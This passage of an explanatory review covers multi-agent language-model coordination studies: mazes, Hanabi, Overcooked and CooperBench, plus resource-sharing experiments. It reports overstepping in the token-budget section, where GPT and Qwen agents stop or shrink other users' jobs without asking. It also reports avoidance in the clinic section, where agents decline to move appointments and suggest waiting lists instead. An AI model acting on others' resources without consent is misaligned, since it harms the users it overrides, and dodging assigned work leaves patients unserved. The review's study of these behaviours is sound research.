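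Scoring faults make Claude Sonnet 4's improvement with other models hard to interpret. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes explored the maze separately, which the scoring program could not follow and counted as failure. A partner that insists on a single shared position would prevent this, so the improvement could come largely from producing transcripts that the program can read.

But not all of its failures come from the scoring. Davidson and colleagues also saw copies of Claude Sonnet 4 get stuck asking each other to confirm the previous move instead of proposing the next one. A partner that proposed the next move anyway could break that loop, which would be a real benefit of mixing models. Rescoring the runs in which the agents split up, or repeating them after telling the agents that they share one position, would show how much each problem contributes to the failures.

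The faults also affect comparisons with the midpoint. If Claude Sonnet 4's true same-model score is well above 0.48, the midpoints for its mixed pairs are too low and those pairs look better than they are. Three of the 16 maze pairs above the midpoint therefore need checking: Claude Sonnet 4's pairs with Grok-3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

### Families and companies

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-4.1. Davidson and colleagues see this as a sign that models from one family might work well together because they learned similar habits. But Flash is also a better collaborator than GPT-4.1, with a same-model score of 0.76 compared with 0.55, so Flash-Lite could be benefiting from a stronger partner instead.

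Comparing partners of similar strength avoids this problem. Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini have nearly equal same-model scores, and Davidson and colleagues paired each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1. The table gives weighted outcomes averaged over which model opens, with success rates in brackets.

| | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 (0.46) | 0.53 (0.33) |
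| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 (0.14) | 0.46 (0.14) |

Each larger model scores at least 0.10 higher on weighted outcome when paired with the small model from its own family. Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a higher success rate with its own family's small model, but GPT-4.1 does equally well with either partner. This is some evidence that models collaborate better within their own family, but it comes from only four models.

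In other pairs, models do about as well or better with a partner from a different family. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 0.77 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 with Claude Opus 4.1, even though Opus does better than Flash when each is paired with a copy of itself. Sonnet's success rates with the two partners differ more, at 0.65 and 0.41. GPT-4.1 has nearly the same weighted outcome with Grok-3-mini as with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini, but it solves more mazes with Grok-3-mini (59%, compared with 48% and 45%). Sun and colleagues tested only one same-family pair, GPT-5 with GPT-4.1-nano, which did no better than GPT-4.1-nano with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

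Mixed pairs can also be compared with the midpoint of their members' same-model scores. If pairs that include Claude Sonnet 4 are excluded because of the scoring faults, the maze study has 19 mixed pairs with both models from the same company and 9 with models from different companies. On weighted outcome, the same-company pairs average 0.02 above the midpoint and the cross-company pairs average 0.05 below it. On success rate, the same-company pairs average 0.02 above the midpoint and the cross-company pairs 0.03 above.

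Even the small difference in weighted outcome may not come from pairing models from different companies. Only 3 of the 9 cross-company pairs include a model that scores at least 0.84 with its own copies, compared with 14 of the 19 single-company pairs, and pairs without such a model tend to fall below the midpoint anyway. Any penalty for having a partner from another company is therefore small relative to the differences between models.

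Chirra and colleagues paired the best models from different companies in cooperative games that agents play by writing code, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest of any mixed pair. Davidson and colleagues paired GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only with models from the same developer, and Sun and colleagues did not pair any two of their strong models, so neither study tested how the best models from different companies work together.

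## Cooperative games with unfamiliar partners

Researchers have mostly used cooperative games to pair the best models from different companies. Models that choose each move during the game often fail to coordinate, even in two-turn games. But when the leading models of late 2026 write programs in advance to play for them, the programs work well together, even when the models come from different companies.

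### What the players cannot see

*Hanabi* is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every correct card, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or spends a shared token on a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Tokens are scarce, so players have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning. If Alice tells Bob that his oldest card is a 2, she may mean that he should play it, or that he was about to discard it and should keep it. Bob can tell which she means only if they share a convention.

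*Overcooked V2* puts two cooks in a kitchen where each sees only the nearby squares. In its six standard layouts, only one cook can see which dish to make. Serving the right dish earns 20 points, and serving a wrong one loses 20. In the two "demo" layouts, the informed cook can put the first ingredient into a shared pot for the partner to copy. The two "grounded" layouts have a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the two "test-time" layouts, the informed cook has to signal by standing in a particular spot or putting down an object, and the pair must work out during the game what the signals mean.

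In *Yokai*, players try to gather face-down cards into groups of the same colour. They look at cards privately, move them and leave a limited number of hints. A player can see which cards the partner looked at, but not their colours. If the partner moves one of those cards next to another, it may be a sign that the two match.

### Self-play instead of a solo score

Unlike the maze, these games have no solo baseline. A Hanabi player who could see both hands would not need hints, and a lone cook would lack the other cook's labor as well as their view. Researchers instead measure how much a policy's score drops from self-play to cross-play, where the partner comes from a separate training run or a different builder.

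This drop measures only incompatibility between partners. If two cooks always spend points to learn the recipe because one of them can't see it, they lose the same number of points with any partner who does the same, so their drop is zero. The collaboration gap in the maze would include this loss.

Self-play also means something different for a program than for a model in conversation. When one program controls both cooks, the cooks share every convention. The two copies of Grok-3 in the maze each chose their own notation, so they are more like two programs that one model wrote on separate occasions. A same-model pair in the maze therefore corresponds most closely to cross-play between programs from separate runs of one model, and a mixed pair to cross-play between programs from different models.

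### Hanabi one move at a time

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. On each turn, a model received a description of the game and chose from a list of legal moves. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

Most teams consisted of copies of one model. To test unfamiliar partners, Ramesh and colleagues placed one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams of o4-mini, a weaker player. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams of only o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, as mixed pairs often did in the maze. Replacing one of five o4-mini players with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7, although Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns.

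Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They tested one combination of models, with ten games for each team size. An intermediate score also doesn't show that the models understood each other well, because a strong player can raise a team's score even if some of its hints go wrong.

Part of the difference between o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini came from how well they kept track of the game, which affects how a model plays with any partner, including a copy of itself. In this version, each agent had to work out what every player knew and carry its own notes from turn to turn. When the game software supplied those deductions, o4-mini scored about 3.7 points higher and Grok 3 Mini about 2.1 higher, which would shrink the gap between them from 3.6 points to 2.

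### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Hanabi requires memory, planning and an understanding of the partner all at once, so a low score is hard to explain. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used much simpler games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one, called Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a reward of a point or less.

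The light is useful only if both players agree whether "on" means cat or dog, and they cannot discuss it. Removing the wall guarantees $10 - 5 = 5$ points. If Alice signals with the light and Bob interprets it as she intended with probability $p$, their expected score is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points. Signalling is better only when $p$ is above 0.75, and with a stranger $p$ should be about 0.5.

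In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning of "on" was better than the other, then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Gemini 3 Pro did well with a copy of itself because it kept choosing the same meaning, but this did not help it with other models.

Other models had trouble even with their own copies. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast lost points or broke even in 53% of games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 did so in only 9%, because GPT-5.2 usually spent points to remove the wall. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to 5%. Instead, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 seems to have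 assumed that its copy would find the same signal natural, even though it had no consistent signal of its own.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always made the safe choice. Newer models did not reliably do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often.

The agents did much better when they could learn from results. Over ten rounds of a similar game, always revealing the answer would earn 50 points. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83, so most pairs must have developed a working signal as they played. Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions. This prevented bad guesses about an unfamiliar partner in single-round games, where both models now scored exactly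 5 every time. Over ten rounds, however, they scored only 50 because they kept revealing the answer instead of forming a convention.

#### When names help and when they mislead

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write a program for both players in a single step. The programs usually scored much higher in self-play than with independently written partners. In Cat & Dog, some programs matched the cat with "on" because they listed the cat before the dog and "on" before "off", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and so matched the cat with "off".

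The names of cards and actions sometimes helped players coordinate. In one game, a player can use actions A and C to signal whether they hold card 1 or card 2, for a possible 10 points, or take a safe 8. Different programs all matched 1 with A and 2 with C, and achieved nearly perfect cross-play scores. Agents trained with older methods ignore the names, so they take the safe 8. In another version, only the reverse matching can earn the full 10 every time. The habit of matching in alphabetical order conflicted with this strategy, and cross-play scores fell.

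A shared habit can let strangers coordinate where the theory predicts they can't, but only if they all apply it the same way. Even alphabetical order may differ between languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

### Programs written for strangers

Chirra and colleagues revisited the question with newer models and much more preparation. They gave each model its developer's coding software, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets the model edit files and run programs. The model received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program to play it. During that time, it could test the program in self-play and revise it any number of times, but it could not use the internet, see the game's source code, or play against another model's program. Once play began, the program ran without calling the language model.

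Chirra and colleagues told each model that its program would have to work with partners from independent runs, and warned it against private conventions. Self-play was useful for checking that the program worked, but a high self-play score was not the goal. Each model wrote six programs per game in separate sessions, with the instructions worded differently each time. The researchers then ran 1,024 games for every pairing.

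The table gives results for Overcooked V2, with self-play first and cross-play between separate runs second. The older methods all train neural networks, and some are meant for unfamiliar partners. The middle column gives the older methods' best cross-play score.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play training | Best older method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
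| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

Averaged over the six layouts, agents trained in the ordinary way score 171 in self-play and −17 in cross-play. GPT-6 Astra drops from 179 to 170, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 185 to 176. Both models improve on ordinary training on every layout.

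Astra's programs do not always score highest in self-play. On the grounded layouts, they reach 138 and 152, while ordinary training reaches 154 and 164 with its own partner. This is probably because networks trained together can invent a private signal without a penalty, while the programs lose points for using the button. Astra therefore gives up some points with a familiar partner in exchange for losing almost none with an unfamiliar one.

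The results for Yokai are similar. With nine cards and perfect memory, ordinary training scores 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, and the best older method reaches 4.8 in cross-play. Astra scores 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, and Fable scores 7.0 in both. With imperfect memory, where older methods score close to zero, Astra scores 6.5 in cross-play and Fable scores 6.9. Human pairs averaged 5.7 in that setting, though over only 25 games. With sixteen cards, both models score 8.0 in cross-play.

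#### How the programs adapt

Some of these programs check whether their partner has understood, which the Grok-3 agents in the maze failed to do. In one test-time layout, a cook that Fable wrote starts with 17 possible explanations of what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing. After each delivery, it gives more weight to the explanations that fit what happened.

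One of Astra's programs adapts in both roles. As the informed cook, it puts down a marker and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. It reuses signals that worked and tries a different one if the partner does nothing. As the uninformed cook, it can treat a change of signal halfway through a dish as a correction and set the food aside instead of delivering it. The two cooks exchange no words, but they are grounding their signals in Clark and Brennan's sense.

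The models had time to prepare for such misunderstandings. According to its log, Fable wrote several test partners for its program, including some that read signals differently and some that moved at half speed. It found that its program still failed with a partner that communicated by the number of markers, and recorded this as an unsolved problem.

### Different companies and weaker models

Across the tested versions of Overcooked V2 and Yokai, pairs of programs written by different models scored higher than pairs from separate runs of the best older method. Some of these mixed pairs still scored lower than their programs did in self-play. The most capable models generally did best together, and the top-scoring pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

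These games therefore give little evidence that models from different companies work together less well, at least among the leading models. That fits the maze results, where any extra loss from pairing models across companies was small. But every program in these pairings came from a model that had received essentially the same instructions about unfamiliar partners, so the results don't show how well the programs would work with one whose author wasn't aiming to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

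Weaker models wrote less compatible programs. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 85 in cross-play on the first demo layout but only 8 and 4 on the two test-time layouts, where its self-play scores were also low, at 54 and 67. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher on those layouts, at 95 and 178. GPT-5.5 scored 127 in self-play on the simple test-time layout but only 33 in cross-play, so its programs could often do the task with copies of themselves but not with each other.

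Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens, called Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, that combine several coordination problems:

| Method or model | Block Grid, self-play / cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 / 45 | 64 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 69 | 77 / 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
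| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

The programs again lose far less in cross-play than ordinary training does. Because these layouts are new, the models could not have learned solutions to them from published work. But on Block Grid, ordinary training still does best with its own partner, and both Astra and Fable lose more than a tenth of their self-play score.

### Hanabi with written conventions

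Hanabi is the only one of the three games where older methods remain ahead on ordinary cross-play, and the only one where Chirra and colleagues tested partners from outside the experiment. Some of these partners were bots trained on records of human games. Another, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows the beginner level of the H-group conventions, a set of written rules that human players use to interpret hints.

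| Method or model | Self-play | Separate runs | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Training that encourages randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
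| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

Off-belief learning is a training method that limits what an agent infers from its partner's past moves, so that agents from separate runs reason in compatible ways. When agents from separate runs of the same method play together, both off-belief learning and the method that encourages randomness score close to the maximum of 25. But the method that encourages randomness falls to 11.6 with the human-trained bots and 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. A high cross-play score between runs of one method may therefore show only that the method always arrives at the same conventions.

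The programs score lower than these methods when they play with each other but much higher with the Will-Hanabi bot, even without instructions about its conventions. When the models read the H-group rules before writing their programs, Astra's score with the bot rises from 12.1 to 20.0 and Fable's from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that two copies of the bot score together. Written conventions help less when the partner doesn't follow them. With the human-trained bots, Astra gains about a point from the rules and Fable loses about a point.

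A model must also be able to turn the rules into a working program. With the H-group rules, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score between separate runs fell from 13.2 to 0.9, and GPT-5.5's fell from 13.0 to 7.4. Chirra and colleagues give a team zero when it loses all its lives, so a program that misapplies a rule and plays the wrong cards can score zero. Ramesh and colleagues let such teams keep their points, which makes their Hanabi scores look better by comparison.

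Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training a neural network in self-play while steering it towards the moves chosen by a program based on the H-group rules. With Astra's program as the guide, networks from separate training runs scored 24.1 when paired with each other, 21.8 with the human-trained bots and 22.0 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The program provided conventions that partners could understand, and training improved the network's play within those conventions.

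### What the models already knew

All three games were public before these tests, so the models may have read about them during training. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name and draw the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts and explain their coordination problems. GPT-6 Astra named none and could not describe the problems. Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six. No model drew any layout exactly.

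Astra's programs did about as well as Fable's, so remembering the layouts seems to make little difference. However, a model can draw on material it can't recite, and one that can't name a layout may still know how such kitchens usually work. The results on the new layouts are stronger evidence against memorised solutions, but they don't show whether the models used more general knowledge of cooking games.

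The models knew more about Hanabi. They earned 83–89% of the available points when asked to state the H-group conventions, but only 42–75% when asked to apply them to example hands. This gap may help explain why the written rules helped so much with the Will-Hanabi bot even though the models could already recall most of them.

Shared knowledge could help agents coordinate without a memorised solution. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes *focal points* as choices that stand out because of cues the players share beyond the payoffs. For example, two models that learned from much of the same writing may both assume that standing on the left refers to the first recipe. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared training may have helped and that they could not measure by how much. For a company deploying an agent, such conventions are as useful as any others while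 its partners share them, but they are less reliable with older software or with an agent that received its instructions in another language.

### Comparing programs with conversations

These findings don't directly contradict the losses found in conversation, because the programs were made and tested under very different conditions. One difference is the stated goal. Chirra and colleagues told the models to prepare for partners with other conventions, while the maze agents knew only that their partner's map hid different cells. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but lost more in cross-play, so greater ability doesn't make programs compatible unless compatibility is the goal.

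Hayler and colleagues also explained cross-play to their agents and told them to aim for it, but this was not enough for older models. Practice contributed less to the better results of the strongest model, Astra. On the first demo layout, Astra scored 151 in cross-play when it wrote a program in a single step with no test games, compared with 191 after practice. On the wide test-time layout, it scored 185 without practice and 177 with it. These untested programs did better than the best older method in every setting except Hanabi. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from practice, rising from 88 to 174 on the first demo layout.

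The same model may also behave differently when it writes a program than when it chooses moves. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.6 Sol often signalled with the light instead of giving up reward to remove the wall. Yet the programs it wrote in a single step for the simple grounded kitchen scored 130 both in self-play and with one another, which suggests that they reliably used the recipe button. The comparison is not quite equal, because revealing the answer loses half the reward in Cat & Dog and only a quarter in the kitchen. Still, writing a plan for every situation may make a model more likely to account for what a partner could misunderstand.

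A program can also store the pair's position or the hints exactly, in a variable. A maze agent has to reconstruct the position from the conversation at every turn, and Ramesh and colleagues' players lost points when they had to keep their own notes. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from better bookkeeping rather than better coordination.

Agents that can converse have more ways to repair a misunderstanding, but they can also misunderstand each other's messages. A program in Overcooked V2 has only a few signals and soon sees how its partner responds to them. *CollabBench* (2026) found that agents that could send messages in a cooking game still scored 23.1% lower with simulated players of different personalities than in standard teams of similar agents. Some of those players were anxious and indecisive, though, so they may simply have been worse at the game.

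A direct comparison would have the same models do the same task in conversation and through programs. The split-map maze could work if messages were limited to a few symbols and pairs of numbers, because a program cannot interpret free text without calling a model. The rules would leave the order of the numbers undefined, so the problem that made the Grok-3 agents fail would remain. One group of agents would choose each message and move during the game, and the other would write a program beforehand. Half of each group would receive the compatibility goal, and the researchers would vary practice separately.

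The experiment would also need a solo-full score for each way of playing, to measure the collaboration gap as well as the drop from self-play to cross-play. Both groups should have the same memory aids, since *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* warns that the design of the software around a model can change its measured coordination. Finally, some partners should come from builders who never received the compatibility goal, because a supplier's agent may well be more like the Will-Hanabi bot than like Astra's programs. Without the written conventions, Astra's programs averaged 19.4 in Hanabi with one another but 12.1 with that bot.

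## Software work and shared resources

Workplace agents edit shared code, book time on shared calendars and spend from shared budgets, often without knowing the other agents' instructions. In most experiments with such tasks, a team does worse than one agent that handles everything, although teams can do well when the work splits easily into separate parts. Nearly all of these teams consist of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about how agents from different companies work together.

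### Two features on separate branches

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks for coding agents, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds one feature. An agent can read only its own feature's description. It works on its own *branch*, a separate copy of the code, so it cannot see what its partner is writing. The two can message each other at any time. When they finish, a program merges the branches and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them.

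Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every set, so the two features can always coexist. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the separate features conflict. In one task from the template library Jinja, for example, each agent has to add an option to the same function. One option makes grouping case-sensitive, and the other reverses the order of the groups.

In the solo condition, one agent implements both features, so it reads both descriptions and sees all the code. In the paired condition, two copies of the same model each implement one feature. The table gives success rates calculated from the number of tasks solved.

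| Model | One agent, both features | Two copies, one feature each | Loss as a share of the solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Published summaries of this loss disagree. The workshop abstract of *CooperBench* gives an average drop of 30%, and the later conference abstract changes this to "at least 30%". Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on the project, as saying that the best coding agents lose "nearly half their capability". Yang's description is closer to the task counts. The five models solved a total of 1,039 tasks alone and 558 in pairs, a 46% drop, and the average loss is 41% if each difficulty level is weighted equally. The average drop in percentage points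 is about 15, so that doesn't explain the 30% figure either. "At least 30%" is therefore true of these models on average, but it understates the loss.

A pair can also fail because one agent cannot write its own feature. In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could implement its feature alone, and the best models still failed about half the time. This is good evidence of a coordination problem, though an agent that implemented a feature once might fail on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to its partner.

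They also found that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. This shows that two programmers can do the work without seeing each other's branch. It is weaker evidence that agents are worse at coordinating. A single GPT-5 agent solves fewer than half of the tasks, so the people may have just been better programmers.

In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent added one more feature. But if every feature had the same independent chance of working, the rates would have been much higher, at about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

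### What messages changed

Letting the agents talk made almost no difference to their success rate. Averaged over the five models, pairs succeeded in 17.6% of tasks without messages and 17.1% with them, even though some models spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating.

Khatua and colleagues' finding that messages gave no benefit depends on how they merged the code. A standard merge fails when both branches change the same lines. If the standard merge did not produce working code, they tried keeping both sets of lines, and then used a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. With the standard merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3% to 16.7%. The extra steps removed this advantage because they recovered more work from pairs that did not exchange messages. Messages could therefore save considerable effort in a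 project where people must fix every conflict.

Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly discussed which lines each would edit rather than what the code should do. In the Jinja task, the two agents exchanged ten messages, mainly about line numbers. One agent then reported the wrong default for the case-sensitivity option, and its partner never corrected the error.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They told agents to prevent merge conflicts and to specify exact file paths and line numbers, but not to agree on how the features should behave. Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the instructions helped only slightly. But they mostly targeted overlapping edits and missing status updates, so they did not test whether agents would do better if asked to agree on the features' behaviour first.

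### Larger groups of newer models

The CooperBench models date from 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with newer models, all versions of Claude. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a *pull request*, a proposal that takes effect only when someone merges it.

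Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games the agents built were bad. There is no score for one agent building the game alone, so it is unclear how much of the poor quality was due to working in a group.

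Groups did better at finding security flaws. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the core directories Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

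The group's advantage may therefore come mainly from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find, which independent agents could also have done. Still, the group's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 findings overlapped with those of the independent agents. The task also suits a group because a flaw that one agent misses, unlike a bad change to shared code, does not spoil another agent's work.

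Groups had much more trouble when no single agent knew enough to decide. Anthropic gave groups of four copies of a model hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every agent has favour the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other Claude models did so in 17–36%, although one agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Mythos 5 also coped better with false reports. In a routing task where one of four scripted informants lied, its accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

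Copies of one model can also be too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Unlike players in the lever game, agents sharing a limited resource often need to make different choices. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, and the agents flooded the queue. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Groups of different models might spread their requests more evenly, but Anthropic did not test any.

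### When a team beats one agent

The kind of task makes a large difference even when nobody deliberately splits the information. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget constant. In the first kind of team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers. In the second, an orchestrating agent directs the work. In the third, all the agents talk to each other, and the fourth combines the second and third. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

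The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives the results for each benchmark. The table shows gains and losses relative to a single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
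| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |
| Workbench | Routine office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can look at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. Crafting an item, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item, while a team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. With a fixed budget, the team's messages used up computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

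Kim and colleagues also found that teams are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle, which seems right because each configuration on those two benchmarks used only 20 tasks, so one extra success changes the score by five percentage points. The rule is also better at predicting when a team won't help than when it will. Of the three benchmarks below the threshold, only financial analysis shows a large gain, while Workbench shows a small gain despite being well above the threshold.

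The earlier losses occurred in the mazes and the 32-task suite, which one agent can usually solve alone. By Kim and colleagues' threshold, nobody should add a second agent to these tasks by choice.

But a low solo score doesn't guarantee that a partner will help. MiniMax-M2 solved only 36% of the CooperBench tasks alone, yet two copies working together lost a larger share of that score than pairs of any other model. Agents in CooperBench can't see their partner's code or instructions, a restriction that Kim and colleagues' teams didn't face. The rule also can't help a company whose supplier won't share its data, because the company can't use a single agent with access to everything.

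### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Agents from different organisations will usually serve different people and see different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with teams in which each agent acts for one user. The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Each team used copies of one model.

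The study has 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of them make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In the first environment, agents share a budget of language-model tokens for running researchers' jobs overnight. In the second, a merge queue, they share the machines that test code before a release. In the third, a clinic, agents for urgent patients must find appointments in a full calendar. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. The table gives the score for Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. Clinic scores are the share of bookings that succeeded, and the other scores are a share of the best possible result.

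| Environment | What each agent does not know at the start | Coordinator | Team that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | How important other users' jobs are | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | How important other users' changes are | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Other patients' needs and, in half the scenarios, some facts about its own patient | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Personal assistants | Other users' requests | About twice the team's rate | Not comparable |

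#### Budgets and merge queues

In the token-budget environment, 4 to 16 agents can start jobs and can stop or shrink anyone's jobs. In one scenario, four users ask for 288 million tokens when only 100 million are available. Messages helped, since teams without them reached only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But many agents in larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four acted at some point, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

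GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so the group score can reward behaviour that the users would object to. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

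Adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

A similar fix worked in the merge queue, where teams without guidance paid little attention to which changes mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the last change on the list. The teams reached 97%, above the coordinator's 92–93%. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents when they were also told to drop the last change.

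#### Clinics and group bookings

In the clinic task, an agent must move a routine appointment to book its patient before a deadline, and someone must then rebook the displaced patient. Agents often avoided moving anyone. Opus 5 tended to choose a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

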